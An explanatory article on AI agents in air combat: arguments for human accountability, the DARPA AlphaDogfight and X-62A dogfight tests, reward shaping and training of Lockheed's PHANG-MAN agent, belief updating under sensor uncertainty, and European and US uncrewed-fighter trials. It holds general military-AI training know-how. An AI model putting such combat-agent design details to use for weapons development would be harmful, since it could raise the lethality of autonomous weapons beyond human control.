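A court can try a pilot or a commander, and an air force can dismiss one, but neither can do anything comparable to software. In a November newspaper column quoted in Forces News' *Airpower*, Smyth wrote that "technology must enhance human judgement, not replace accountability". Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports that a US Senate committee adopted a measure from Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy pilot, intended to require "ultimate human responsibility" in the use of force.

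Unlike the other three, this argument does not depend on people performing better. Suppose, to use invented figures, that people wrongly attack three targets in every 1,000 engagements and software wrongly attacks one. Requiring a human decision would then mean two more mistaken attacks per 1,000 engagements. Someone who still insists on it needs a reason other than accuracy. They might believe that it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill a person, or that commanders take more care over where they send their weapons when they expect to answer for mistakes.

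The need for accountability also doesn't determine when a person must decide. The officer who chose the area and the permitted targets the night before could answer for an attack, perhaps more fairly than a crew member who had two seconds to press a button. Requiring approval from someone who has no time to understand the decision gives investigators a person to blame but doesn't prevent mistakes. Accountability therefore justifies human authority over the use of force, but not, without a further reason, a pilot in the fight.

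### Dividing the work

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction was between AI that supports the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it, and AI that controls it. In the same article, retired general Joseph Votel favours using AI to help select targets because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can. General David Allvin of the US Air Force had earlier described a similar split for intelligence work. According to the Air Force's report of his remarks, algorithms handle speed and volume so that analysts can make "that human decision".

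If air combat were divided this way, software would fly the aircraft, operate the sensors and make many of the moment-to-moment tactical decisions. People would decide what to protect or attack, where the aircraft may go, what they may fire at and when to stop. For example, a pilot leading four uncrewed jets might tell them to guard a tanker, stay west of a river and fire only at aircraft the pilot has approved.

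Brigadier General James Valpiani managed AIR, the DARPA programme behind the Florida F-16 tests, until July 2026. In the agency's announcement he said that AI had "tremendous potential to help humans manage this complexity" in beyond-visual-range combat, but that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in the fog and friction of war and how far people could trust it. His caution deserves some weight, because the head of a programme has more reason to promote it than to doubt it. He told Aerospace America that the tests would expose agents to the uncertainty, deception and degraded equipment that pilots normally face. DARPA expects the flights to prepare the way for human pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft.

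Smyth's version moves people further from the fight. Ryan (2026), in *RAF's Next Fighter Could Be Its Last Crewed Combat Jet*, reports Smyth's view that machines will increasingly take the dangerous missions, while people direct them, set operational limits and stay accountable. Smyth expects Tempest, the fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan plan to bring into service from 2035, to be "perhaps the last crewed fighter we will ever build". He sees the question as one of balance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and does not base his prediction on people mattering less.

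Some supporters of dividing the work treat the arrangement as temporary. Ryan notes that Britain's Strategic Defence Review keeps crewed fighters central to air defence until AI and autonomous systems become capable and reliable enough. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, which sells weapons against drones, expects the human role to shrink in stages. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that Hiatt would begin with people in the loop and work towards having them start the system and then stay outside the loop. Hiatt has a commercial interest, but the problem he describes is real. A crew facing a mass of drones may have only seconds to act and needs to save its scarce interceptors. Other speakers on his panel worried about enemies whose AI agents operate under less oversight.

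The weak point of the divided-work view is that after a person sets a limit, someone or something must still apply it. An aircraft can obey "Attack only enemy fighters" only if enemy fighters are identified correctly. If software identifies them, its mistakes can lead the aircraft to break the limit while appearing to follow every instruction. If a person identifies them, the aircraft may have to wait and so respond more slowly. The same division of work could therefore succeed over open sea in wartime and fail near an airline route.

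### Where the three views part

Those who favour the machine, those who favour human command and those who would divide the work disagree about six matters of fact:

1. **Close-range combat:** whether agents that beat pilots in simulated dogfights also beat them in real aircraft.
2. **Long-range combat:** whether the machine keeps its advantage when sensors are noisy, identities are doubtful and the enemy is jamming and deceiving.
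3. **Unpredictability:** whether an agent has to predict its opponent correctly to win, and whether pilots can find lasting weaknesses in it.
4. **Missile defence:** how much time a crew has, and what it can usefully decide in that time.
5. **Mistaken targets:** whether people, automated systems or the two together attack the wrong target least often.
6. **The remaining human work:** which decisions people can make well before a fight, and how many uncrewed aircraft one pilot can direct during it.

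## Close-range combat: what the contests between AI and pilots showed

DARPA first put software against a fighter pilot in August 2020, in a simulator, and the software won 5–0. In September 2023 the agency and the US Air Force tried the same thing with real jets. They have not published the score. The clearest official statement is about a later flight, which it describes as "roughly an even fight".

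Both contests belonged to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which aimed to make pilots trust software enough to leave the manoeuvring to it. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to develop the software in simulation, move it to small drones and finally fly it in full-size aircraft such as F-16s. Pope and colleagues explain that ACE began with dogfights because pilots have to master the basic manoeuvres of close combat before they can take on harder missions such as escorting other aircraft.

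### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA chose eight teams, ranging from a four-person firm to Lockheed Martin, and gave them less than a year. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, where DeMay and colleagues worked, built the simulator around an open-source model of how an F-16 flies. It also supplied practice opponents. The simplest, called Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed, while the best, AlphaMav0, had learned by fighting earlier versions of itself.

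The AI agents improved quickly from a poor start. The eventual winner was Heron Systems, a small company. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* quotes Ben Bell, who helped lead Heron's team, as saying that a week before the first trial its agents "were not very good at flying at all". On the last day of the finals, one of the four remaining agents still crashed three times, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

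Each bout put one F-16 against another with guns only, and the simulator did not model any shells. An aircraft simply lost health for as long as it was inside a zone in front of its opponent's nose. The zone was the two-degree cone described earlier, and it ran from 500 to 3,000 feet (about 150 to 910 metres). With *d* for the distance in feet, the rule was:

damage per second = (3000 − *d*) / 2500

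An attacker does 0.8 damage per second from 1,000 feet away and 0.2 from 2,500 feet. If an aircraft starts with a health of 1, an attacker needs to keep it in the cone for 1.25 seconds at the shorter distance and 5 seconds at the longer one to defeat it. An aircraft also lost if it flew below an altitude of 1,000 feet, and a bout with no loser after five minutes was a draw.

Under these rules a head-on attack is very effective. Suppose two fighters fly straight at each other and close at 400 metres per second, or about 1,310 feet per second. They cross the whole zone in 1.9 seconds. The total damage from a perfectly aimed pass is 1,250 divided by the closing speed in feet per second, or about 0.95, which is almost enough to destroy the other aircraft. A slightly slower pass would destroy it.

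Heron's agent fought this way and, as mentioned earlier, made passes within 100 feet of a collision. The simulator counted no damage below 500 feet, so the agent gained nothing by flying closer than that. The near-collisions were probably a side effect of aiming at the opponent until the aircraft were 500 feet apart. The American training rules that keep pilots 500 feet apart also normally forbid them to face each other directly, so pilots have little chance to practise against such an attack.

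The finals ran from 18 to 20 August 2020. The agents fought the laboratory's opponents on the first day and each other on the second, and the best four went into a knockout on the third. Heron beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 and then Lockheed Martin 16–4. Over the whole event it scored 213 kills against other programs and lost 16 times, a success rate of 93%.

It then faced a human pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, which takes only a small number of Air Force pilots. They fought five bouts, starting at various altitudes with neither side at an advantage. In the first four, Banger flew much as F-16 pilots are trained to fly and lost quickly, around the merge, when the two aircraft first pass each other. In the fifth, Banger turned hard out of the plane in which the two aircraft were manoeuvring and lasted longer, surviving the early passes,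 but still lost. Banger did not fire a shot in any of the five bouts. One longer bout is too little to show whether a pilot with more attempts would have found a way to win.

Justin Mock, a DARPA official who commentated on the match, credited the agent with "superhuman aiming ability". But he said the trials were not definitive and that the AI worked "in this limited area, in this specific scenario". Javorsek, who ran the trials, also spoke of a "limited environment" in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

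### How the runner-up learned to fight

Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, also beat a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course 5–0. Pope and colleagues describe in detail how they built it. They used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in which the agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts itself to make actions that led to reward more likely. The result is a policy, a rule stored in a neural network that turns the current situation into movements of the stick, rudder and throttle.

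The particular method, soft actor-critic, trains two kinds of network together. The actor chooses commands, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from them. The agent also gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied, so that it goes on trying alternatives instead of settling on the first thing that works. In symbols, training looks for the policy that maximises the expected sum of

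*r* + *α* × *H*

over the steps of a bout, where *r* is the reward at each step, *H* measures how random the policy's choices are, and *α* sets how much that randomness counts.

An untrained agent almost never gets its nose within a degree of an opponent. If it received a reward only for doing damage, it might never receive one, and so would learn nothing. The team therefore wrote extra rewards by hand, with advice from fighter pilots. Engineers call this reward shaping. One of these rewards depends on the track angle *θ*, the number of degrees between the agent's nose and the opponent:

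reward = −(*θ* / 180)^*λ*

With *λ* = 1, improving the aim from 10 degrees to 1 degree raises the reward by 0.05. The policies that specialised in shooting used *λ* = 4/9, which raises the reward by about 0.18 for the same improvement. The smaller exponent makes the last few degrees count for more, which suits a weapon with a very narrow cone. Another term penalised flying low. The penalty reached half its full size at 1,300 feet and almost its full size at the 1,000-foot floor, so the agent's reward fell before it flew low enough to lose the bout.

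The team trained three policies with different mixtures of such rewards. The control-zone policy tried to get into a position behind the opponent where it could not be shaken off. The two shooting policies had no reward for getting behind and learned to attack from every side, including head-on. For the aggressive shooter, the weight on a hit rose from 2 at 2,900 feet to 4 at 1,000 feet. For the conservative shooter, it was 3 at any distance, which gave it less incentive to take risks for a closer shot.

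A fourth network, the policy selector, chose ten times a second which of the three should fly. The policies issued commands 50 times a second. Both levels reduced the value of future reward by 1% per step, so the selector, with fewer steps per second, gave more weight to later rewards. A reward five seconds away was 250 steps away for a low-level policy, which reduced it to about 8% of its value, but only 50 steps away for the selector, which reduced it to about 61%. The selector could therefore give weight to a better position several seconds later, while the policy under it handled the next second or two.

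An agent that trains against one opponent may learn only how to beat that opponent. PHANG-MAN trained against 30 opponents, as well as copies of itself. It started with easy scripted ones and met harder ones once it was winning more than half its bouts. After that, the software chose opponents based on recent results, so the agent fought the difficult ones more often. The software kept each opponent's share of the bouts between 0.2% and 11.7%. Some of the opponents imitated the other teams' agents. Training a low-level policy took up to a month, and training the selector took up to a week.

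The team tested each version of PHANG-MAN in 300 bouts against three opponents, from good, bad and neutral starting positions. The first version won 157 and lost 105. The version that went to the finals won 191 and lost 57, with the rest drawn. Twenty-six of those 57 losses came in the 100 bouts against the conservative shooter flying alone, although one of PHANG-MAN's own three policies was of the same kind.

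PHANG-MAN lost 16–4 to Heron despite scoring 7% more hits, but its hits came from farther away, where each did less damage. It seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet and manoeuvre for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking. Under the contest's damage rule, an aircraft that breaks off at 800 feet gives up about 23% of the damage available in a head-on pass.

Pope and colleagues suspect a training shortcut. They gave both aircraft ten times the normal health so that fights would last long enough to learn from, and this taught the agent that it would have time for another pass. They also gave it no information about the opponent's remaining health, so it sometimes let a nearly beaten opponent escape. The reward formulas they published suggest a further cause, that the agent did roughly what it was rewarded for but the rewards did not quite match the contest's scoring. A scaling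 factor halved the reward for a hit at 1,000 feet and cut it to about 2% at 800 feet, just where hits counted most in the contest.

The same caution might have been an advantage in a real war. Pope and colleagues argue that it would suit missions in which the aircraft has to survive and nose-to-nose attacks are ruled out. Heron's agent was better under AlphaDogfight's rules, but an air force wouldn't necessarily prefer it.

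### How much the two 5–0 scores prove

The agents had information that no fighter has. Besides the noise-free position, speed and attitude mentioned earlier, PHANG-MAN received the opponent's rate of roll and its angle of attack (the angle between the aircraft's nose and the oncoming air), which changes as the aircraft pulls into a turn. The agent received the start of a roll as a number within 20 milliseconds, while a pilot has to notice it by eye. DeMay and colleagues, who helped run the contest and regard it as a success, list "perfect state information" among its unrealistic features.

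Leaving out shells also made aiming simpler, because the shooter only had to point at the target and didn't have to allow for how far it would move while a shell was in the air. The "superhuman aiming" Mock described was therefore skill at keeping the nose on a moving aircraft, which is a large part of real gunnery but not all of it.

The pilot's conditions were also artificial, in ways that partly helped. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and flew with a joystick, without the feel of a real aircraft. But the headset showed the opponent's distance and closing speed, and the display flashed red when the pilot was taking hits. An icon pointed to the opponent whenever it was out of view, which made losing sight of it much less dangerous. Banger also didn't have to endure 9 g in turns. A real cockpit would have been more familiar but more tiring, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

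The scores alone show that the agents were better in this simulator, but there were too few bouts to show by how much. If the bouts were independent, an agent evenly matched with the pilot would win a five-bout match 5–0 about 3% of the time, and a pilot with a 45% chance of winning each bout would lose all five about 5% of the time. Across Heron's and Lockheed's matches combined, pilots with a 26% chance of winning each bout would lose all ten about 5% of the time. Banger never managed to fire a shot, which is stronger evidence of a large gap than the number of wins.

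Tiny numerical differences could also change the result of an individual bout. Pope and colleagues ran the same network with the same inputs on two types of graphics processor and found that the outputs differed by about one in a million. They suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently. At 50 commands a second, the differences grew until the aircraft were in quite different places, which sometimes turned a win into a loss or the reverse. To deal with this, the team truncated the inputs to six decimal places and the commands to two, and trained the agent on the truncated numbers.

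That sensitivity favours neither the pilot nor the software, so its effects should roughly cancel out over hundreds of bouts, and it's mainly a reason to distrust small samples. It matters more for the move to real aircraft. Gusts, worn parts and late sensor readings cause errors far larger than one in a million, and an agent that has not trained with such errors may respond badly. Pope and colleagues planned to add imperfect information to their simulator for that reason.

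The result is still meaningful because the simulator's F-16 had to obey a detailed model of flight, the pilot was an expert, and two separately built agents each won every bout. Software with an accurate track of its opponent seems able to out-fly and out-aim a very good pilot at close range. It is doubtful whether an aircraft can supply such a track, and whether the agent's best tactics are still available when the aircraft can break and people are on board.

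### The first dogfights in real aircraft

In December 2022 the ACE team began flying AI agents in the X-62A VISTA, the F-16 that the Air Force's Test Pilot School uses for such experiments. At first the aircraft's computers simulated the opponents and weapons. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who then managed ACE, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", according to DARPA. In September 2023 the X-62A fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot over Edwards Air Force Base in California.

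According to the Air Force's account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. The X-62A flew defensively at first, then offensively. In nose-to-nose engagements, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they were just over a second apart.

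The two pilots aboard the X-62A switched between AI agents to compare them and never had to take over the flying, according to Defense News (2024). Engineers could load new software while the aircraft waited to take off, and the crew could switch versions of an agent between engagements. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, called this a "paradigm change" in how engineers develop aircraft software.

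Officials refused to say who won. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* gives national security as the reason. Hefron added that the question would miss much of the tests' purpose, which was to show that the team could test such agents safely. His objection was reasonable, because a total would have combined results from several agents, repeated software changes and starting positions that deliberately favoured one side. Even so, the team could have published results by agent and starting position. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the officials' phrase "performed well" means that the agents usually won.

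Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* cites Hefron as saying that the AI consistently beat human pilots in the simulations before the flights, but that those simulations lacked rules on how "not to break the airplane". The simulated wins therefore overstate what the agents could do in a real jet, because the agents could turn harder than a real airframe could withstand. The team added those limits before the live dogfights.

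The safe distance also made Heron's winning tactic much less effective. Under AlphaDogfight's damage rule, an aircraft that never comes closer than 2,000 feet can do only 16% of the damage possible in a full head-on pass. Agents in the X-62A therefore had to win mostly by manoeuvring for position, where a skilled pilot's training is more useful. The crewed F-16 had to keep the same distance, so the restriction did not necessarily make the contest unfair.

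The team mainly wanted to prove that the agents could fly safely. Valpiani told reporters that ACE defined trust as following the written safety and ethical norms that human pilots learn, while still achieving the aims of the fight. He said that some of the agents' behaviour differed from what the team expected. DARPA said in a video that the X-62A never broke the norms for safe flight. Both statements can be true, because an agent can manoeuvre in unexpected ways and still keep a safe distance.

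The caution was justified. Valpiani pointed to dozens of mid-air collisions among American F-16s and F/A-18s over the previous few decades, all with people flying. He also noted that no process existed for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning, partly because engineers often cannot tell why such software chose a particular action. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that seeing the programme as about dogfights "misses the point". Dogfighting was a demanding problem that let the school start testing this kind of AI in the air.

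### "Roughly an even fight"

A fuller official statement followed a flight on 2 May 2024, when Kendall, still head of the Air Force, rode in the front seat of the X-62A while an AI agent flew it against an F-16. The F-16's pilot had 2,000 to 3,000 hours of experience, which usually puts a pilot one step below the top Air Force rating, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In F-16 Dogfight, AI and Human Pilots Are ‘Roughly an Even Fight.’*

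Kendall described the flight at two events in Washington on 8 May. He had tried three versions of the agent in 10 or 12 set-ups, pressing a button on his control stick to start the automation each time. The agent then manoeuvred the aircraft into position to use a short-range missile or its gun, but nobody fired a live weapon. "It was roughly an even fight," he said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force’s Kendall* (2024), adding that the AI would have done better than a less experienced pilot. He considered the technology promising but "not quite ready yet".

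The phrase is the best official evidence on the matter, but it is weak. Kendall was a passenger and a strong supporter of the technology, and he was summarising, not giving a score. The U.S. Air Force described the test points as parts of a dogfight, so many of them may have had no clear winner. Even if there were 12 complete bouts and each side won six, that is so few that the agent's true chance of winning a bout could be anywhere between about 21% and 79%. His remark about less experienced pilots was a prediction, as no such pilot flew against him that day.

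Still, "even" is informative, because a supporter of AI fighters who had just watched one win easily would probably have said so. Four years earlier, simulated agents had won every bout against weapons-school graduates, whereas newer agents flying a real jet matched an experienced pilot. The AI had apparently lost some of its advantage, but the published evidence isn't enough to separate the effects of safety rules, structural limits and less perfect information.

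Copp (2024) reports in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* that by May 2024 there had been about two dozen flights like the first dogfight, and that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots in the air. This is more favourable than the earlier account, but they can both be true because the team was testing several agents and some were better than others. During Kendall's flight the two aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other, closer than in 2023. Kendall felt about 5 g, well short of the F-16's limit of 9 g, so the flight did not show how agent and pilot would compare in the hardest turns.

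### What a "routine" AI dogfight is in 2026

In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described AI systems as routinely flying mock dogfights between fighters within visual range. In the flights that officials have described in detail, an AI agent controls a specially equipped test jet against another aircraft, from a starting position the testers chose. The weapons are simulated, both sides follow safety limits, and a pilot on board starts the agent and can stop it. Such flights can become routine for a test squadron long before an air force is willing to use the agent in combat.

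The newer F-16s flying in Florida extend the work from one unusual aircraft to ordinary ones. According to DARPA, engineers let software operate the flight controls and sensors without altering the jet's core software. That makes it easier to repeat tests on several aircraft, which a proper estimate of win rates would need. In its July 2026 announcement, DARPA credited the X-62A with proving that an agent could fly a fighter in a dogfight, but again gave no scores.

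Testers have since moved on from close-range combat. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) describes eight X-62A flights spent on the infrared-guided intercepts mentioned earlier. The next stage of DARPA's work in Florida concerns several aircraft fighting beyond visual range. Kendall had given a reason for this shift in 2024, when he said that the uncrewed jets the Air Force plans to buy could fight at close range but would mainly find enemy aircraft with sensors and attack them from far away.

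## Long-range combat: whether the advantage survives real sensors and uncertainty

In the AlphaDogfight simulator, each agent received its opponent's exact position. In the first real dogfight involving AI agents, the X-62A and the crewed F-16 sent each other data directly throughout the fight, which the Air Force disclosed only later, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. An enemy aircraft would not share its data, so in beyond-visual-range combat the pilot or the software has to work out where the enemy is from sensor readings that may be late, wrong or missing.

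Since May 2025, AI agents have flown fighters in long-range exercises on live sensor data, and one has faced a crewed opponent. Agents can therefore do parts of this job in a real aircraft, but none of the teams has published a score, so it is unclear whether the agents do it better than a pilot.

### Deciding on an incomplete picture

In the earlier dogfight example, the target could shift about 11 metres before a shell arrived. Suppose a missile takes 40 seconds to arrive. In that time, a target flying at 300 metres per second that makes a steady 5 g turn and heads back the way it came ends up more than 18 kilometres from where a straight course would have taken it. The shooter therefore has to estimate what the other pilot is likely to do.

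The enemy also tries to hide from sensors or deceive them. Designers shape stealthy aircraft to reflect little of a radar's energy back to it, and jammers transmit radio signals that drown out the echo or imitate it. TWZ points out that infrared search and track sensors are immune to radio jamming and can help find stealthy aircraft. However, these sensors have the problems with distance and cloud described earlier.

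Engineers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. There is a true state, which here includes where every aircraft is and what its crew intends. There are also actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and a reward. The decision-maker never receives the state itself, only observations that depend on it. The best available substitute is a belief, meaning a probability for every possible state, and the best action is the one with the highest expected long-run reward under that belief. Each new observation changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

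new belief in *s′* ∝ P(observation | *s′*) × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, action) × old belief in *s*

The sum runs over every earlier state *s* and moves the old belief forward in time. The first factor then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and a final scaling makes the probabilities add up to one. The Kalman filter is the special case where motion is linear and all errors follow a bell curve.

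Suppose there is a 70% chance that a contact is a fighter and a 30% chance that it is a decoy. A sensor reports "fighter" for 90% of fighters and 40% of decoys. After one such report, the probability of a fighter is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.12), or 84%. A second independent report raises it to 92%. But suppose that a decoy that fools the sensor once will fool it every time. Such a decoy is certain to produce the second report, while a real fighter has a 90% chance of producing it, so the probability of a fighter falls slightly, to about 83%. Taking more readings reduces the error from random noise but may not expose a decoy that has already fooled the sensor.

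Actions also affect what the decision-maker learns. Switching on a radar gives better information about the enemy, but the enemy may detect the transmission. The 2020 contest could not test how well an agent handles this trade-off, because it gave agents exact positions.

Uncertainty does not automatically favour the pilot, who has the same sensors. A computer can update its estimates for dozens of tracks at once, and will do it well if the probabilities it uses are about right. If the enemy uses a decoy that nobody has modelled, the 40% in the example is only a guess, as a pilot's estimate would be, and the software may report a wrong answer with high confidence.

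Fast reactions matter less in long-range combat than in a dogfight. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) trained agents for simulated long-range fights and made them hold each heading and speed for about five seconds, so that they would commit to a manoeuvre. That is ten times as long as a young adult's choice reaction time. If five-second decisions are good enough, most of the machine's advantage in reaction time is irrelevant.

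Most learned agents do not calculate a belief explicitly. Engineers can instead give the neural network a memory, so that it can infer from recent readings what the latest one leaves out. Dantas and colleagues measured how much this helps on a different task. They recorded 30 simulator flights in which a Brazilian Air Force pilot attacked a ground target, and trained networks to reproduce the pilot's commands. They scored the networks by *R*², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for doing no better than always giving the average command. With 16 quantities as input, including speeds and accelerations, a network without memory scored 0.73 and one with memory scored 0.97. With only the seven quantities that instruments report directly, the scores fell to 0.32 without memory and 0.67 with it, so memory made up for a good part of the missing information. The typical size of the errors was similar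 for both networks in this second test, so the gain was in following the shape of the manoeuvre.

Cooperation makes the problem even harder, because two aircraft on the same side may detect different things and the radio link between them may fail. A common remedy is to use full information during training but have each agent act only on its own observations afterwards. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained simulated fighters this way in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*.

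### The gap between simulation and flight

Agents learn in simulators because nobody can fly millions of practice fights in real jets. A policy that wins in the simulator can fail in the world if the aircraft, the sensors or the enemy behave differently there. Engineers can measure differences in how the aircraft responds by flying it and comparing the results with the simulator. They can measure sensor differences only in part, because an enemy's jamming may be unlike anything on a test range. Differences in enemy behaviour are the hardest to measure, because the enemy is trying to act in ways the simulator doesn't predict.

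More computing power does not close this gap by itself. The Swedish manufacturer Saab, which makes the Gripen fighter, trains its own agents and recently gained access to a computing centre with 1,152 Nvidia processors. It can now run a one-hour simulated flight a billion times in the period that 1,200 runs used to take, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026). Suppose an agent wins about half its simulated fights. With 1,200 runs, the estimate of its win rate has a typical error of 1.4 percentage points, and with a billion runs the error is 0.0016 points. But if the simulator gets the enemy's missiles wrong, and the true win rate is ten points lower, both estimates are wrong by about ten points. The extra runs are still valuable because they let engineers train against many more versions of the enemy, which helps if one of them is close to the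 real one.

### What the flight tests tested

A human baseline is how well pilots perform on the agent's task under the same conditions. Without one, readers cannot tell from the agent's success rate whether it outperforms pilots.

| Test | Target or opponent | Who supervised | Published human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur on the Gripen E, May–June 2025 | Gripen D with a human pilot | Safety pilot aboard | None |
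| X-62A missile evasion, announced February 2026 | Simulated missile | Safety crew aboard | None |
| X-62A infrared intercepts, April 2026 | T-38 jet; no report that it evaded | Not stated | None |
| VENOM F-16, announced July 2026 | None mentioned | Pilot aboard, with a switch | None |
| Saab's agents on the Gripen E, announced November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | None |

In the X-62A's evasion tests, the surface-to-air missile existed only in software. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI* describes how the agent took control on a signal that a missile was coming and flew the escape manoeuvre without the pilot touching the controls. Lockheed Martin had trained the agent in hours on billions of simulated missions. Engineers then checked it in a detailed simulator that reproduced the X-62A's modified flight controls. The agent's behaviour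 carried over consistently from simulation to flight across more than 100 test points, the separate set-ups planned before a flight test. After each flight, the team could replay the data in simulation and load a revised agent within hours.

This is good evidence that the simulator represents the aircraft well, even in hard manoeuvres, but weak evidence about whether the agent would survive a real missile. The missile was simulated, so no sensor had to detect it, and the agent did not have to notice the threat or decide whether a warning was false. If training and the flight tests used the same missile model, which seems likely, the tests would not have revealed errors in it. A more useful figure would be the share of missiles the agent escaped, compared with the share that pilots escaped from the same starting points.

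**Intercepting on infrared data.** Two months later the X-62A flew its 27 intercepts, using an infrared pod that American fighters already carry on operations. The pod tracked a T-38, a small training jet, and passed the data to the agent, which flew the X-62A into position for an attack. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the Test Pilot School finished all the ground testing within three months. Unlike earlier flights, these tested whether the agent could cope with whatever data the sensor delivered.

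Neither Kohler nor Lockheed Martin reports whether the T-38 tried to escape or how many attempts failed. Even if none failed, an agent with a 90% success rate would have about a 6% chance of completing 27 intercepts in a row. The target belonged to the testers, so the exercise presumably didn't involve deciding whether it was hostile. Pilots also routinely fly to a position behind or beside a known aircraft, so the agent could do this perfectly without being better than they are.

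In a parallel project, the school installed an agent from another supplier and tested software that stops an aircraft from breaking limits its users set. The next upgrade will add a radar, which would let the X-62A measure distances itself and let testers find out how jamming affects an agent.

The flight of an ordinary F-16 in Florida, which DARPA announced in July, was mainly a test of equipment. DARPA describes no opponent and no task on which the agent could win or lose. The flight matters because the VENOM project is converting six F-16s, while the X-62A is a single aircraft. With several aircraft, agents can fly together, which long-range combat requires and one jet cannot test. The Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which will use these aircraft, aims to test several agents in live flight and to improve how well its models forecast what happens in the air. Lieutenant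 Colonel Patrick Highland, who took over AIR in July, called the flights "an early glimpse" of how agents might change air warfare.

**Centaur against a crewed fighter.** The Swedish flights of 2025 came closest to a long-range contest between an AI and a human pilot. Helsing's Centaur agent controlled a Gripen E over the Baltic Sea, using the aircraft's own sensors. By the third flight, on 3 June, it was flying against a human-piloted Gripen D, an earlier two-seat version. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the testers varied the starting distances, speeds and angles. A radar aircraft supported both sides, and in some runs the testers cut off the command data to see how Centaur performed without it. The pilot aboard the Gripen E supervised Centaur's flying and could intervene. Centaur told the pilot when to fire, but each simulated shot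 required the pilot's action.

Helsing (2025) claimed that Centaur "already offers human-level capabilities" in controlling aircraft on complex missions, but gave no figures. Marcus Wandt, a Saab executive and test pilot who flew with it, was more cautious, saying it was "not a given" that a pilot would beat an opponent with AI support. He thought some pilots would still have a chance, though "that will change fast". His experience gives his opinion some weight, but he works for one of the two companies promoting the result. Even a score would have been hard to interpret. The Gripen E is a newer aircraft than the D, so a win could have come from the aircraft or its sensors rather than the AI, and neither company has explained how free the opposing pilot was to try to win.

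*KI-Pilot schlägt menschliche Piloten* (2026) reports, on Helsing's word, that Centaur won several simulated air fights against real pilots at a demonstration for a German minister in September 2026. n-tv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026) adds that Helsing's uncrewed jet, the CA-1 Europa, should make its first real flight in 2027. The wins mean little without the number of fights, the pilots' experience and the information each side received. Helsing also had good reason to choose conditions that suited its product, since it was presenting to a minister.

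Saab revealed in autumn 2026 that it had been flying its own agents on the Gripen E for around two years. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that an agent controlled the aircraft in long-range combat scenarios after Saab's agents had logged millions of simulated flight hours. Peter Nilsson, who heads Saab's advanced programmes, told journalists on 30 October that the agents were ready for operational use. He said the only delay was the time the Swedish air force and its procurement agency needed to absorb them, which might be "months, or single digits of years".

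An agent can be ready for use without being better than a pilot. AIN's list of tasks includes assessing an area and judging the damage after an attack, and Saab intends the agents to help pilots in the cockpit as well as to fly uncrewed aircraft. An agent that gives a busy pilot sound advice could be worth having even if it would lose a fight to that pilot. Saab has not published results showing which of these jobs its agents do well.

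### Missiles fired by uncrewed jets

Uncrewed jets began firing air-to-air missiles in tests at about the same time. Firing a missile is a separate achievement from choosing the tactics that lead to the shot, so these tests do not prove that AI can now fight at long range.

Both of the US Air Force's prototype collaborative combat aircraft have now fired an AIM-120, starting with Anduril's YFQ-44A. In Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), Mark Shushnar of Anduril says the YFQ-44A took off, the company's software received a track of the target, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage it, and the aircraft fired "as instructed". The aircraft fired a real missile at a target that existed only as data. General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, said the missile "was tracking the target" but declined to give details.

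A human operator therefore authorised this shot. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, officials state as a principle of the programme that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons". General Dale White says in the same release that they can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person decides to fire and software handles the steps that follow. Neither the officials nor Shushnar indicate whether any of that software was a learned agent, so it could all have been conventional programming.

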